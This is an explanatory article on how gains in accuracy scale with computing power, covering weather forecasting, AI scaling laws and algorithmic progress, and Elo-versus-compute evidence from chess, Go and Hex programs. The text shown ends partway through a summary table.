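# Returns to Computing Power in Scientific Prediction

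## How returns to computing power are measured

Scientists make many of their predictions by calculation. A weather center starts from measurements of the present atmosphere and calculates, in short steps of simulated time, how air, heat and moisture will move. An oil company simulates sound waves passing through rock, compares them with recorded echoes, and corrects its map of the subsurface. Programs that predict a protein's shape or choose a chess move also rely on very large numbers of arithmetic operations, and they generally do better when they can perform more of them. In weather prediction, the computing power used in the models has risen about a trillionfold, according to Neil Thompson, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in MIT News' *Q&A*. Forecasts have also improved, but by a much smaller factor.

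In economics, the return to an input is the extra output that comes from using more of it. Returns are diminishing when each additional unit of input adds less output than the one before. In science, the return to computing power is the gain in accuracy from a given increase in computing power. The size of this return matters to anyone deciding whether a larger machine is worth its price. Forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could advance science also depend on assumptions about this return, because AI systems take a great deal of computing power to build and run.

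### Operations, machines and tasks

Computing power, or compute, can mean the number of arithmetic operations that a task uses or the number that a machine can perform in a second. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored to a fixed number of significant digits. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because "FLOP" usually refers to a total number of operations and "flops" to operations per second.

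A machine's capacity is a rate, measured here in exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. The fastest machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen, which reached 2.198 exaflops in the November 2026 edition, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The score comes from Linpack, a test program that solves a large system of linear equations, and is about 80 percent of the machine's theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops (TOP500, 2026). Xinhua reports 0.022 exaflops, one percent of the Linpack score, on the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, which moves data through memory much as many physical simulations do. The ranking may therefore greatly overstate the capacity a simulation can use. This matters less for a study of returns, because such a study compares machines with one another,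 and a constant overstatement cancels.

Computation per task is the total number of operations used to make one forecast, choose one chess move or predict one protein. It equals the machine's capacity in operations per second, times the seconds the program runs, times the share of that capacity the program uses. Capacity can grow while computation per task stays the same, as when a center doubles its machine's capacity and then runs twice as many forecasts.

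Training compute is also a total. It counts the operations used to train a machine learning model, that is, to adjust its millions or billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until its output fits a set of examples. It excludes the operations performed when the model is later used. The research group Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, a language model from xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. LineShine would need more than seven years to perform that many operations at its Linpack speed. The comparison is loose because Linpack works with 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses shorter ones that chips can process faster.

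Because these quantities range so widely, their growth is easiest to count in tenfold steps. A doubling is 0.30 of a step, and the trillionfold growth in computing power used for weather prediction is twelve steps.

### Logarithmic returns and power laws

Researchers mostly describe returns to computing power with one of two formulas. For logarithmic returns the formula is

P = a + b log₁₀ C

where P is performance, C is computing power, and a and b are constants that the researcher estimates from data. The logarithm counts tenfold steps: it is 3 for a thousand and 6 for a million. Each step therefore adds the same amount, b, to performance.

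Suppose that a is 0 and b is 1. A performance of 3 then takes 1,000 operations, a performance of 4 takes 10,000, and a performance of 5 takes 100,000. Going from 3 to 4 takes 9,000 more operations, while going from 4 to 5 takes 90,000 more, ten times as many for the same gain. If b were 0.5, each unit would take a hundred times as many operations as the last. Under this formula, small additions of computing power improve performance very little. In the MIT News interview, Thompson gives the example of an organization that goes from 100 computers to 101; with b at 1, the extra machine adds 0.004 of a unit.

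The other formula is the power law,

P = k C^g

in which each tenfold step multiplies performance by the same factor, 10^g. With an exponent g of 0.05 that factor is 1.12, so ten times the computing power brings a gain of 12 percent. Doubling performance takes 2²⁰ times the computing power, or about a million times. Where P is an error that ought to fall, the exponent is negative, and at −0.05 a tenfold step removes 11 percent of the error.

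Any power law with an exponent between 0 and 1 has diminishing returns, and when the exponent is very small, the curve is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic one. In the table below, a power law and a logarithmic curve both start at a performance of 100 and rise by the same amount in the first step.

| Tenfold steps in computing power | Logarithmic returns | Power law, exponent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
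| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 124 | 126 |
| 3 | 137 | 141 |
| 6 | 173 | 200 |
| 12 | 246 | 398 |

The curves differ by about one percent after two tenfold steps, a gap that ordinary scatter in the data would hide, but they are far apart after twelve. A researcher whose records cover only a few steps may therefore be unable to tell which formula is right, even though the choice will largely determine the result of any long extrapolation.

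The shape of the returns also depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means expected odds of ten to one, so the rating is a logarithm of the odds. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points, it multiplies the odds by the square root of ten. The same program, playing the same opponents, then has logarithmic returns when measured in ratings and power-law returns, with an exponent of 0.5, when measured in odds.

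### Exponential growth and steady progress

Diminishing returns this severe would soon slow progress sharply if computing power grew by a fixed amount each year. With b again at 1, a laboratory that starts with one computer and buys another every year raises performance by 0.30 with its first purchase and by 0.04 with its tenth.

If computing power instead grows exponentially, multiplying by a factor G every year, its logarithm rises by log₁₀ G a year. Performance then rises by the same amount each year, b log₁₀ G, so the chart of accuracy against time is a straight line. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computing power that grew at exactly this rate would gain 0.15 of a tenfold step a year, or a full step in a little under seven years. The training compute of leading language models has grown much faster, by a factor of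 5 a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is 0.7 of a step a year, or a full step about every 17 months.

AI offers an example of the straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It assumes that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve as the model's capability passes the test's difficulty. On this scale the best models of the day improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fitting procedure uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume a straight line. But the slope has not stayed constant. On a rescaled version of the index, Epoch AI finds gains of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (trained to work through a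 problem at length before answering) appeared, against 6 points a year for models without such training. Logarithmic returns and steady growth in training compute would have kept the slope constant, so something besides the size of training runs must have contributed.

### Scaling laws and algorithmic progress

In machine learning, the best-known measurements of returns are scaling laws, which are fitted power laws that link a trained model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. OpenAI researchers published an influential set for language models in 2020. They measured error by the loss, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the text that actually comes next. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that because the exponent for compute was 0.050, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. He concludes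 that the laws are remarkably smooth but describe remarkably poor returns. He also points out that successive models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 improved visibly, but each used around 70 times the training compute of the one before.

The loss cannot fall toward zero, because no model can fully predict what a person will write next. A plain power law has no such limit, so researchers often subtract a floor, called the irreducible loss, and fit the power law to the remainder. If the floor is 1.9 and the loss is 2.9, cutting the reducible part by a tenth lowers the total by only about 3 percent.

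Other statements about AI also describe returns as logarithmic. OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, which Forethought reproduces, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute used for training and for answering, each plotted separately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, generalized this in 2025, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it, as PC Gamer reported. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can test his claim as it stands.

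Better methods can raise performance without more computing power. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the compute it saves. If a new method needs 1,000 operations to match what the old one did with 3,000, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold algorithmic progress a year for AI. At that rate, a training job that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Cheaper chips don't count as algorithmic progress because they lower the price of each operation, not the number of operations needed.

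Under logarithmic returns, a compute-equivalent gain of 3 has the same effect as 3 times the compute, raising the whole line by 0.48b without changing its slope, b. The performance gains from compute and algorithms therefore add. Ord takes compute to grow by a factor of 4 a year and algorithmic progress to contribute a further factor of 3, which together make a factor of 12. Algorithms account for a little over 40 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who plotted performance against compute alone would attribute all the progress to compute and find a slope about 1.8 times the true one.

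In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), including Thompson, found that the factor of compute a better method saves can depend on scale. Earlier work had put the total gain in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested saved less than a factor of 10. They attributed most of the rest to gains that appear only at large scale. When they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design, the Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. The new design changed the scaling exponent, which conflicts with Ord's view that better algorithms lower only the constant. The largest models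 in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the account of the full historical gain relies on a long extrapolation.

If the result holds, some of what looks like algorithmic progress would not have happened without more compute, and no single percentage can divide the credit between algorithms and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their training runs were getting larger. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs. If this explanation is right, the past record understates what algorithms can achieve without more compute.

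### The study by Thompson, Ge and Manso

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) is the main attempt to measure returns across several fields, and it faces the same difficulty. Economists credit information technology with a large part of national productivity growth, but Thompson, Ge and Manso considered the evidence either too abstract or too anecdotal. They wanted to know how much computing power itself had improved results that people care about. They studied five domains, choosing chess and Go because they are long-standing yardsticks of computing, and weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration because they are economically important.

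Most earlier work measured computing power by spending on information technology. In the MIT News interview, Thompson objects that this year's chip may cost the same as last year's but be much more powerful, and that the statistical adjustments for quality are hard to get right. The three researchers therefore counted operations. They could count different things in different domains, and they distinguished a system's capacity from the computation used for a single task.

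Thompson, Ge and Manso use a production function, an economist's formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Here the output is playing strength or forecast accuracy, and the inputs are computing power, skilled people and other equipment. Economists commonly assume that output varies as a power of each input. In 2022 the researchers reported that their data departed from this convention, because linear improvements in outcomes required exponential increases in computing power. The abstract of the 2023 version presents the same finding as "in line with economic theory". The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers also fitted power laws and found only small exponents. A power law with a small exponent nearly matches a logarithmic formula over the range of most data.

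The result that drew most attention was that computing power "explains" between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these domains. In a regression, which fits a line through data, that word normally refers to a statistic called R-squared. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto define it by comparison with the crudest possible prediction, which is to guess the average every time:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the fitted line) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

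An R-squared of 0.94 means that the line's squared errors add up to 6 percent of those from guessing the average. It does not mean that 94 percent of the improvement would disappear without the computers. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* uses simulated data to show that R-squared stays the same when cause and effect are swapped, and that it depends heavily on how widely the input varies. In one simulation, it fell from 0.94 to 0.15 when the input covered a narrower range, although the line predicted just as well. A domain in which computing power grew through twelve tenfold steps will therefore tend to show a higher percentage than one in which it grew through four, even if each step improved performance equally. R-squared also cannot be used to choose between the logarithmic formula and the power law when the researcher has fitted the power law to the logarithm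 of performance, because the two values then refer to different quantities.

A high R-squared is weak evidence that computing power improves accuracy, because both have risen for decades and any two quantities that rise together will give a high R-squared. Thompson, Ge and Manso ran statistical checks for this, but their main argument for causation comes from engineering practice. Thompson told MIT News that before weather centers spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine, they run their model for longer on the computer they have and establish that the forecasts improve, then buy one fast enough to finish the longer calculation in time for daily use. He also said that forecasts at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration improved abruptly when it installed larger computers. The three researchers also appeal to what economists call revealed preference, reasoning that organizations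 that keep paying for bigger machines presumably benefit from them.

The engineers' trials are the strongest of this evidence because they come close to a controlled experiment in which only the amount of computation changes, which makes it very hard to argue that the correlation is an accident. Willingness to pay is weaker evidence because it reflects what buyers expected and is little guide to the size of the gain. An abrupt improvement after a new computer is installed is stronger evidence than willingness to pay but weaker than the trials, because a center may introduce a new version of its model at the same time, and both changes would then have contributed to the improvement.

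A trial of this kind also measures something narrower than the regression does. It measures how more computation affects an existing program, over perhaps a doubling or two. The regression covers decades in which, as Thompson stresses, users had to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of machines 10 or 100 times more powerful, so its slope includes the value of that redesign. It may describe quite accurately how computing power and human ingenuity have advanced together, but a laboratory that bought ten times the computing power and changed nothing else should probably expect a smaller gain than the slope implies.

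## Chess programs and deeper search

Researchers can directly test whether progress in computer chess comes from faster machines or better methods by running an old program on a new computer, or by limiting a new program to the computation an old computer could supply. Computation also affects performance in a simple way, because a program can look further ahead on a faster machine.

### Searching a tree of moves

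A chess program generates the positions that could arise from the current one and scores each. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the usual scale, in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. Such scores are crude and can show a player well ahead when the opponent is about to capture that player's queen.

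Looking ahead corrects many of these errors. The possible continuations form a tree, with a branch for each legal move and further branches for each reply. One move by one player is called a ply. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward, assuming at every ply that the player to move will choose their best move. This procedure is called minimax.

A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. If there are always 36, a program must score 1,296 positions to look two plies ahead and 2.2 billion to look six plies ahead. Each further ply multiplies the work by 36.

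Alpha-beta pruning reduces this multiplier without changing the move the program chooses. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it an advantage of three pawns. It then tries a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that would limit its advantage to two pawns. The second move can't be worth more than two pawns, so the program drops it without looking at the opponent's other replies.

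The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If there are b moves in each position and the search is d plies deep, the full tree has b^d end positions. In lecture notes, Sturtevant (2013) gives the cost with pruning as about b^(d/2) when the program always tries the best move first and b^(3d/4) with an average ordering. The worst ordering saves nothing. With 36 moves in each position, the approximate numbers are:

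| Depth in plies | No pruning | Average ordering | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,296 | 216 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.7 million | 46,656 | 1,296 |
| 6 | 2.2 billion | 10 million | 46,656 |
| 8 | 2.8 trillion | 2.2 billion | 1.7 million |
| Multiplier per ply | 36 | 14.7 | 6 |

Perfect move ordering doubles the depth a program can reach with a given amount of work, but each further ply still takes six times as much work as the last. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.3 plies, however fast the machine already was.

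Current programs also discard or cut short lines of play that merely look poor. In a single search from the starting position, the open-source program Stockfish 17 examined about 631,000 positions to reach a nominal depth of 20 plies and 41 million to reach 40 (Stockfish test data, *Useful data*). Each additional ply in that range increased the number of positions by only about 23 percent on average. These plies are not equivalent to those in the table, because the program ignores most legal moves. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the program therefore misses some short checkmates until it reaches high depths, although a plain search would find them sooner.

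### Elo ratings and the regression

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player who leads by x points should score, on average, this share of the available points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of just under 76 percent. Players gain rating points when they score better than the formula predicts and lose them when they score worse. On the scale for human players, the grandmaster threshold is 2,500, and the highest rating in Regan's account is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and ratings from separate groups of players are hard to compare.

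Thompson, Ge and Manso collected ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. The ratings are based on games against people up to 2006 and on the World Computer Chess Championship after that. They measured computing power in positions examined per second, as does this section unless noted. In a regression with 31 observations, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings.

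A lead of 242 points gives an expected score of 80 percent, or odds of about four to one. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6.

The three researchers also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves and got an exponent of 0.05. That number means little, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent without changing any predicted result.

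Computing power in chess grew by 0.14 tenfold steps a year, so a slope of 242 Elo points per tenfold step implies a gain of about 34 points a year, close to the actual average of 37.6. This doesn't establish that better hardware produced those 34 points, because better programming also raises the number of positions examined per second. When Stockfish's developers turned off one programming shortcut, its speed fell from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second and it lost about 68 Elo points. The regression would count the gain from that shortcut as an effect of computing power. The slope also falls to 93 points when the researchers compare changes between observations instead of levels.

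### Deep Blue

Engineers at IBM used the same kind of calculation to plan Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Thompson, Ge and Manso quote the team's rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 Elo points. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) gives a more detailed calculation. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second when it lost to Kasparov in 1989. The designers estimated that it was 350 points weaker than Kasparov, and they added 200 points to the gap because he had studied its games. They expected each further ply to add about 200 points and require six times the speed, so they needed three more plies, or about 150 million positions a second, to close the gap. Gaining 550 points this way implies 236 points per tenfold increase in speed, close to the regression's 242.

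The forecast was nearly right. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the 1997 machine averaged 126 million positions a second on its longer searches and won by 3.5 points to 2.5. In three minutes it could examine about 23 billion positions, enough for fewer than seven plies without pruning, or about 13 if each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by six. They estimate that it searched all lines of play to an average depth of 12.2 plies, and it followed selected lines much further.

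But the team had changed more than Deep Blue's speed. An earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996 while searching 50 to 100 million positions a second, and by the regression's slope the increase to 126 million should have added only 25 to 100 points. Campbell and his colleagues judged that the machine already searched well enough and spent most of their time between the matches on its scoring function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. The result of the second match doesn't show how much each change contributed.

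Two older comparisons held the program fixed. In the 1970s, a program called Chess 4.5 played more than 200 rating points better on a supercomputer ten times faster than its usual machine. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had his machine Belle play itself at different search depths, and found that each additional ply added about 200 points up to a depth of eight, after which the gains shrank considerably.

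Later machines searched deeper than Belle and played well above the level that its curve predicted. Hsu and colleagues guessed at three reasons: Belle's design may not have suited faster search, later programs chose more carefully which lines to follow, and a deep search may need different chess knowledge. Under any of these explanations, more speed kept improving play partly because programmers adapted their programs to it.

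Deep Blue also shows why counting positions can be a better measure than counting floating-point operations. IBM's *Deep Blue* lists the machine at 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second, but special-purpose chips did most of the chess calculation. Hsu (1999) estimates in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. At 126 million positions a second, it would need up to five trillion instructions a second.

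### Old programs on new machines

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, would have played on older computers. Hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine in a game, matching each limit to the speed of an old processor. At 68 million instructions per second, the program reached a rating of 2,850, about Kasparov's level in 1997. A 486 desktop computer on sale in 1994 could run 70 million instructions per second. Better software would apparently have let an ordinary computer match the champion three years before a supercomputer did.

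Hippke estimates that modern methods were worth as much as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power. The advantage was smaller at the speeds of still older machines, which are too slow for even a good method to achieve much. The test was a simulation that kept memory constant, which probably overstates how well the oldest computers would have played. Its results also imply a lower return to computing power than the regression does. Stockfish 8 had about 3,400 points at 100 billion instructions per second and lost 550 points over 3.2 tenfold reductions in speed, or about 174 points per reduction.

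A second test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), gave an old program more computation. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, processors at a similar price became about eight times faster. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. That is 50 percent of the gap between the two versions on a public rating list and 30 percent of the larger gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke concluded that computing power explained 30 to 50 percent of recent progress.

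That range is probably too high. The gap between the versions is a difference in software at equal computing power, so the total gain is that gap plus the hardware gain. Measured in speed, hardware supplied three doublings (a factor of 8) and software five (a factor of 32), which makes hardware's share 38 percent. The same calculation in Elo points gives 33 percent with the rating-list gap and 23 percent with the other. All of these estimates are based on games of 30 seconds or less.

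Stockfish's developers have since compared version 14 with version 17, released in 2024. In games with 10 seconds per player, the older version needed about six times as much thinking time to play equally well. In 60-second games it needed about 16 times as much, although the developers must have extrapolated this figure, since the largest handicap they list is eightfold. The newer version's advantage thus seems to grow with the computation available, much as the Transformer's advantage over older language models grows with scale.

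### Neural evaluation

One large software gain came in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network to score positions. Large networks are slow, which leaves less time for search. Stockfish's network avoids most of this slowdown because a single move changes only a few pieces. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* explains that the program updates the network's very large first layer from its previous result and fully recomputes only the small layers after it. Stockfish can still examine millions of positions a second.

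In a tournament among Stockfish versions with five seconds per player, the first version with the network gained 174 to 217 Elo points on its predecessor, depending on the openings. No other release gained as many as 100. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which uses Stockfish to study how research effort turns into progress, equates about 329 Elo points with a tenfold increase in speed. At that rate, the network improved play as much as a computer three to five times faster would have. The rate agrees with the developers' rule for speedups of under about 5 percent, but giving an older Stockfish eight times the thinking time added only 218 points, or 241 per tenfold increase. At that lower rate, the network's gain equals that from a five- to eightfold speedup.

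Positions per second do not include the computation used to train the network. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, was trained on more than 100 billion positions, and version 19 on hundreds of billions. A regression on playing speed would therefore count the benefit of this training as an improvement in method.

More training can also stop helping much while more search still helps a lot. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network near the end of its training was rated about 2,340 with 64 searches per move and about 2,700 with 400. Further training added 16 points at the lower setting and produced no lasting gain at the higher one. Each rating came from only 100 games, so small differences could be chance, but the gap between the two settings is too large to be.

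### Draws and the limit of play

Nearly everyone who has studied the question believes chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. Strong programs already draw nearly all their games against similar opponents when they start from balanced positions, which makes the differences between their ratings smaller. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a convincing match victory with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner's score is 58.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points.

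The test of Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 shows the effect. The table lists how much Stockfish 14 gained from eight times the thinking time. "Uneven" openings give one side an advantage from the start, which makes draws less common. In each pair of games, both programs get a turn with the better side.

| Seconds per player before the increase | Openings | Elo gain from eight times the time | Elo gain per tenfold step |
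|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Uneven | 183 | 202 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 123 | 137 |
| 60 | Uneven | 118 | 130 |
| 60 | Ordinary | 64 | 71 |

For a fixed program, extra computation adds fewer rating points as play improves, and fewer still when draws are common. A program that already draws with its strongest opponents has few points left to gain from them. In the last row, 92 percent of game pairs were tied once the older version had extra time. A single slope of 242 points fitted to six decades of programs can't describe returns at this level of play.

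Part of the decline comes from the Elo scale. The developers also calculate a second rating from only those pairs of games that one side won. In ordinary openings, Stockfish 17's Elo lead over Stockfish 14 shrinks from 108 points in 10-second games to 72 in 60-second games, but its lead on the second scale grows from 155 to 205. Newer versions are still improving, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

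Buyers of chess computers lost interest in maximum speed well before programs reached this level. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. They concede that this weakens the evidence for cause and effect after 1997, because people who spend less have less reason to check that more computation helps. In 1999, after Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov, Hsu wrote that anyone willing to pay could build a machine more than a hundred times faster using the same chips. The regression's slope implies that it would have been nearly 500 points stronger than Deep Blue.

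## Go programs, from search to learning

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but the search methods that worked in chess produced weak Go programs for decades. No program beat a professional without a handicap until 2015, 18 years after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov.

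### Why chess search failed

Go has far more possible moves than chess. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. If every Go position had 361 moves, each further ply would multiply the work by 19 even with perfect move ordering, compared with 6 in chess. Ten times the computing power would then let a program search 0.8 plies deeper in Go, compared with 1.3 in chess, and a Go game often lasts more than 200 moves.

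Scoring the positions is even harder. A chess program can get a usable score by counting the pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be clear for dozens of moves. A program that searched only a few moves ahead had no reliable way to judge the positions it reached.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by playing games out to the end. The program starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position that is not in its tree, it adds that position and plays random or nearly random moves until the game is over. It updates the running average of every position along the way with the result. After thousands of these playouts, it chooses the move it has visited most.

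The program needs no scoring function for unfinished games, and it spends little time on moves that keep losing. It can also easily use extra computing power, because more playouts make the averages more reliable. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, the method soon brought a program to the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9×9 board. In 2008 the creators of one such program, MoGo, ran it on supercomputers.

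### Moving computation into training

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, added neural networks to this search. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in 2016. It had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

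Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo, a program of the same type, decides which move to explore next. It picks the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

where V is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of playouts that have tried it, and T is the number of playouts for all moves together. Suppose T is 100. A move with V = 0.55, P = 0.3 and 60 playouts gets 0.60. A move with V = 0.50, P = 0.2 and only 10 playouts gets 0.70, so the program explores it next, although its results have been worse.

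The search usually finds better moves than the policy network would alone, so training adjusts the policy network toward the moves the search found, and the value network toward the actual result of the game. The improved networks then guide the search in the next round of games. Computation used for search during training improves play in later games, even when the program searches very little during play. AlphaZero's main Go training run used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for several days, or about 41 chip-years.

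### The regression for Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso measured computing power in Go by the floating-point operations per second of the machine that played, which leaves out the computing used for training. In their 104 observations from 1990 onward, ratings rose by 246 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as the 242 points in chess. But computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88 percent in chess, and ratings were typically about 400 points from the fitted line, compared with 180 in chess.

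The Go slope holds up better than the chess slope when the researchers compare changes between observations. It falls to 209 points, while the chess slope falls to 93. They give the growth in computing power as 100-billion-fold in one place and 390-million-fold in another. Their fitted growth rate of 0.29 tenfold steps a year supports the smaller number.

The strongest programs are rated far above the regression line. If the regression measures speed in gigaflops (billions of operations per second), as the researchers' growth estimates do, the line gives 1,501 points at one gigaflops. Reaching 3,800, the rating they give for the human champion Shin Jinseo, would take about 2.2 exaflops, the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2026. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, when no machine was nearly that fast. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,135 would require a machine about 270,000 times faster still.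 The trend in computing power therefore can't explain the jump that came with learned networks, nor does it explain the one that followed Monte Carlo tree search.

Some of the scatter probably comes from errors in the ratings. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. The researchers inferred each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the size of the handicap, then converted the rank to Elo points with a table from the European Go Federation. A rating inferred from one or two such games could be far off. Such errors lower R-squared, so better methods may not account for all of the remaining 51 percent of the variation.

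The hardware is uncertain too, because nobody outside DeepMind knows exactly how many processors AlphaGo used against Lee, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso. They add up 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 48 TPUs, and count each chip as 16 processors, as in Deep Blue, for a total of about 36,000, or 75 times Deep Blue's 480. Because chips had also become about 100 times better, they estimate that AlphaGo had 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. But they point out that one TPU contains about 65,000 multiplying units, and counting those would give more than three million for the TPUs alone. An error that large in the regression's data would change AlphaGo's predicted rating by nearly 500 points.

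### The Hex experiments

Jones (2021) avoided most of these problems in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by training every program himself. He chose Hex, in which players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their own two sides. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could set perfect play at zero Elo points and rate every other player relative to it.

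Jones trained about 200 networks with his own version of AlphaZero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the depth and width of the networks and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Each pair of agents he compared played 1,024 games. For each board size, he then found the highest rating any agent reached with a given amount of training compute.

On every board, ratings stayed at the level of random play until training passed a minimum, rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and leveled off at perfect play. On the rising part, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. Perfect play took seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. It required about 10¹¹ operations on a 3×3 board and 10¹⁶ on a 9×9 board, according to the fitted curve. Curves fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions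 improved quickly as Jones included more board sizes.

In these games every agent searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search between 1 and 512 positions on the 9×9 board. He found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search at the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single position. Since ten times the training added about 500 points, by this ratio ten times the search would add about 425.

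Whether the exchange saves computation overall depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that one of Jones's networks uses about 4.1 million operations per position, or 2 billion for a 512-position search. If training took 10¹⁵ operations, ten times as much training would add 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and save nearly 2 billion per move, so it would reduce total computation after about five million moves. The extra training makes sense for a program with many users, but not for one that will play a few matches.

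### Other games

Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time, as if each player drew random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its compute, and the highest number won. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the general rule. If one player makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, the best attempt is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the odds are n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives odds of ten to one, or exactly 400 Elo points. Hex agents gained somewhat more than this from each tenfold increase in training compute, while chess and Go programs have historically gained much less from each tenfold increase in compute.

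Other controlled studies have found slopes closer to the historical ones. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained more than 2,000 AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to complete a line. In both games, each tenfold increase in training compute added 220 points until the agents approached perfect play. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They had agents play the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win.

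| Game | Computing power that varied | Elo points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | Positions examined per second | 242 |
| Go, since 1990 | Operations per second during play | 246 |
| Hex | Training | 500 |
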